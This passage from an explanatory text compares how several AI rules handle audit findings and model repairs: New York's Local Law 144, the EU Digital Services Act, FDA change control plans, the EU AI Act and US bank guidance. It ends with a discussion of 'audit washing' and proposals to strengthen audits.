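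Other states give employers different incentives. Cunningham and Witt (2026) explain in *Regulating AI in Employment Decisions* that Illinois has prohibited employers since January 2026 from using AI that has a discriminatory effect. The ban gives employers a legal reason to remove any such effect they find, but it may also discourage them from testing. Connecticut's law, which takes effect in October 2027, requires notices instead of bias audits, but courts may consider anti-bias testing when they judge a discrimination claim. This gives employers a reason to test, and presumably to fix the problems they find, since ignoring them would hardly help their defence.

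### Rules that require a response

The European Union's Digital Services Act goes further than New York's law by requiring a written answer to each audit that finds fault. It applies to online platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU, and works as follows:

1. Once a year, the platform pays an independent firm to audit its compliance with the Act.
2. The auditor gives a positive opinion, a positive opinion with comments, or a negative one. Unless the opinion is simply positive, the auditor recommends specific measures and a timeframe for them.
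3. Within one month of receiving the recommendations, the platform adopts an *audit implementation report* that sets out what it will do. If it rejects a recommendation, it must give its reasons and describe any alternative measures.
4. The platform sends both reports to the European Commission and its national regulator. It must publish them within three months of receiving the audit, though it may remove confidential details from the public version.

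The Act doesn't cover lenders. If it did, and the lender received the finding about southern borrowers on 15 September 2026, it would have to adopt a response by 15 October and publish it by 15 December, including its reasons if it refused to recalibrate the model.

A platform can follow this procedure and change nothing if it explains why. But a written refusal gives the Commission something to investigate, and the Commission can fine a platform up to 6% of its worldwide turnover for breaching the Act. If the platform publishes a promise to make changes, the next year's auditor can check whether it kept it.

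### Approving updates in advance

Regulations sometimes discourage repairs. A manufacturer that significantly changes a medical device in the United States may need a new FDA review, so correcting a model can be slow and expensive. Since 2022, US law has let the FDA approve certain changes in advance through a *predetermined change control plan*.

The plan describes the intended changes, such as retraining on data from new hospitals, and assesses their benefits and risks. It also sets out how the manufacturer will collect the data, retrain and test the model, and release the update, and what results the new version must achieve. If the FDA authorises the plan along with the device, the manufacturer can make those changes without another submission, as long as it follows the plan.

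Suppose a plan for a sepsis model lets the manufacturer release a retrained version without a new review if its AUC is at least 0.82 overall and falls by no more than 0.02 in any age group. A retrained version reaches 0.84 overall but falls by 0.05 among patients over 80. The manufacturer can't release it under the plan, even though it is better on average. The plan also doesn't cover new uses, such as predicting kidney failure.

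Such a plan makes it easier to act on a finding but doesn't create a duty to act. A manufacturer whose model is getting worse could hold an approved plan and never use it, although other FDA rules on unsafe devices would still apply. The plan also works only for problems that the manufacturer foresaw. It is better suited to recalibrating a model than to correcting a wrong target, such as using medical costs to stand for medical need, because changing the target changes what the model does.

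### Monitoring under the EU AI Act

The EU's AI Act places the duty to act on the *provider*, the company that develops a high-risk system or markets it under its own name. High-risk uses include hiring and assessing people's creditworthiness, so a lender that built its own model and used it in the EU would be covered. The provider must have a plan for *post-market monitoring*, the collection and analysis of data on the system's performance for as long as it is in use, to check that it still meets the Act's requirements.

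A provider that has reason to think its system no longer complies must immediately correct, withdraw, disable or recall it. It must also report serious incidents to the authorities, generally within 15 days. An authority that finds a breach can order a correction and set a deadline of at most 15 working days.

The repair may then require a new conformity assessment, the check that a system meets the Act's requirements. The Act requires a new assessment after a *substantial modification*, which is a change that the provider did not plan for in the original assessment and that either affects compliance with those requirements or alters the system's intended purpose.

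If the lender had planned for regional recalibration in its original assessment, it could recalibrate the southern scores without a new assessment. If it hadn't, the change could well count as substantial, because it affects accuracy. As with the FDA's plans, a provider benefits from deciding in advance how it will repair its model. But for credit and hiring systems, the provider normally carries out the conformity assessment itself, so a new assessment doesn't guarantee that an outsider will check the repair.

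These duties don't apply yet. An amendment in 2026 postponed them to 2 December 2027 for uses such as hiring and credit, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products that EU safety law already covers, such as medical devices.

### Guidance for American banks

The model risk guidance that American bank supervisors reissued in April 2026 relies mainly on a bank's own validators and internal auditors. The advantage is that poor results reach people who can change the model, and the bank need not worry about publicity.

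The guidance is not enforceable, so it sets no binding deadline and does not require banks to justify inaction. Supervisors can still object if a bank breaks another rule or operates unsafely.

### Comparing the rules

| Rule | Who receives the finding | Deadline for a response | Must a refusal be explained? | Who checks the fix |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New York's Local Law 144 | The employer, and the public if the employer posts it | None | No | Nobody, though a new audit is due within a year |
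| Digital Services Act | The platform, regulators and the public | One month for a written response | Yes, in public | The next yearly audit, and the Commission if it investigates |
| FDA change control plan | The manufacturer | None in the law on these plans | No, because the plan permits updates without requiring them | The manufacturer, using tests the FDA has authorised |
| EU AI Act | The provider, and authorities for serious incidents | Immediate correction, or at most 15 working days after an authority's order | The provider may dispute a breach but not leave it uncorrected | Usually the provider, unless an authority steps in |
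| US bank guidance | The bank | None that is binding | Not under the guidance | The bank's validators and internal audit |

Of these, the Digital Services Act has the strongest requirement to explain a refusal, and the AI Act has the strongest duty to repair. But that duty begins when the provider has reason to think something is wrong, so a provider that monitors badly may never trigger it. The most common gap is in the last column. For the lender, a good combination would be a public response within a month and a retest by someone outside the firm, using the same measure and tolerance as the original audit.

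This comparison covers what the rules require, but not how many models they have improved. To find that number, researchers would have to test systems before and after audits under each rule, as Raji and Buolamwini did for the named companies, and compare the results with those for similar unaudited systems.

### Audits that lend approval without changing anything

Critics argue that an audit can do harm if a company uses it to appear trustworthy, a practice known as *audit washing*. Costanza-Chock and colleagues warn in *Who Audits the Auditors?* (2023) that companies' claims to have been audited are hard to verify and may make bias and harm worse. An audit may lead a job seeker to trust a hiring tool they would otherwise have questioned, and a regulator to turn its attention elsewhere.

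In New York, Gerchick and colleagues found a vendor that said its audit had ensured its screening was free of any bias, although the public version of the audit didn't appear to include the number of applicants in each group. Some audits used invented applicants, and at least one gave them random scores, which can't show how the tool treats real people. One auditor declared that tools had "passed" even when demographic data were missing for the vast majority of applicants. The researchers found no published audit in which that auditor had failed a tool.

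Farley and Lansang (2025), in *AI Auditing*, argue for mandatory audits by professional auditors who follow set standards under government oversight. In their main example, customers of an insurer complain about high premiums in parts of a town. An auditor with access to the insurer's systems traces the problem to old accident data and draws up a plan to fix it, and later audits check whether the insurer complies. The example includes the diagnosis and follow-up that New York's law lacks. However, an auditor who both designs the remedy and monitors it is no longer fully independent.

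New York's experience only partly supports this reply. The city made audits mandatory and put an agency in charge, but it set no pass mark and did not require organisations to fix the problems found, so it is not a fair test of a complete system. It still shows that oversight can exist in law and hardly happen in practice. Galdon Clavell and González Sendino propose that regulators re-examine a random sample of audited systems, but this would help only if the regulator had the staff and expertise to do it.

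A more modest defence is that weak audits help people design better ones. One auditor told Groves and colleagues that "without the first pancake, none of the other pancakes would be better." The published reports did allow researchers and the Comptroller to see what was going wrong. But legislators may respond to weak audits by turning to other measures, as Connecticut did when it chose notices instead.

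Gerchick and colleagues recommend that future laws require employers to submit every audit to a public repository, keep old reports available and state the version of the tool. Anyone could then check whether a ratio of 0.60 had persisted a year later and whether the employer still used the same version.
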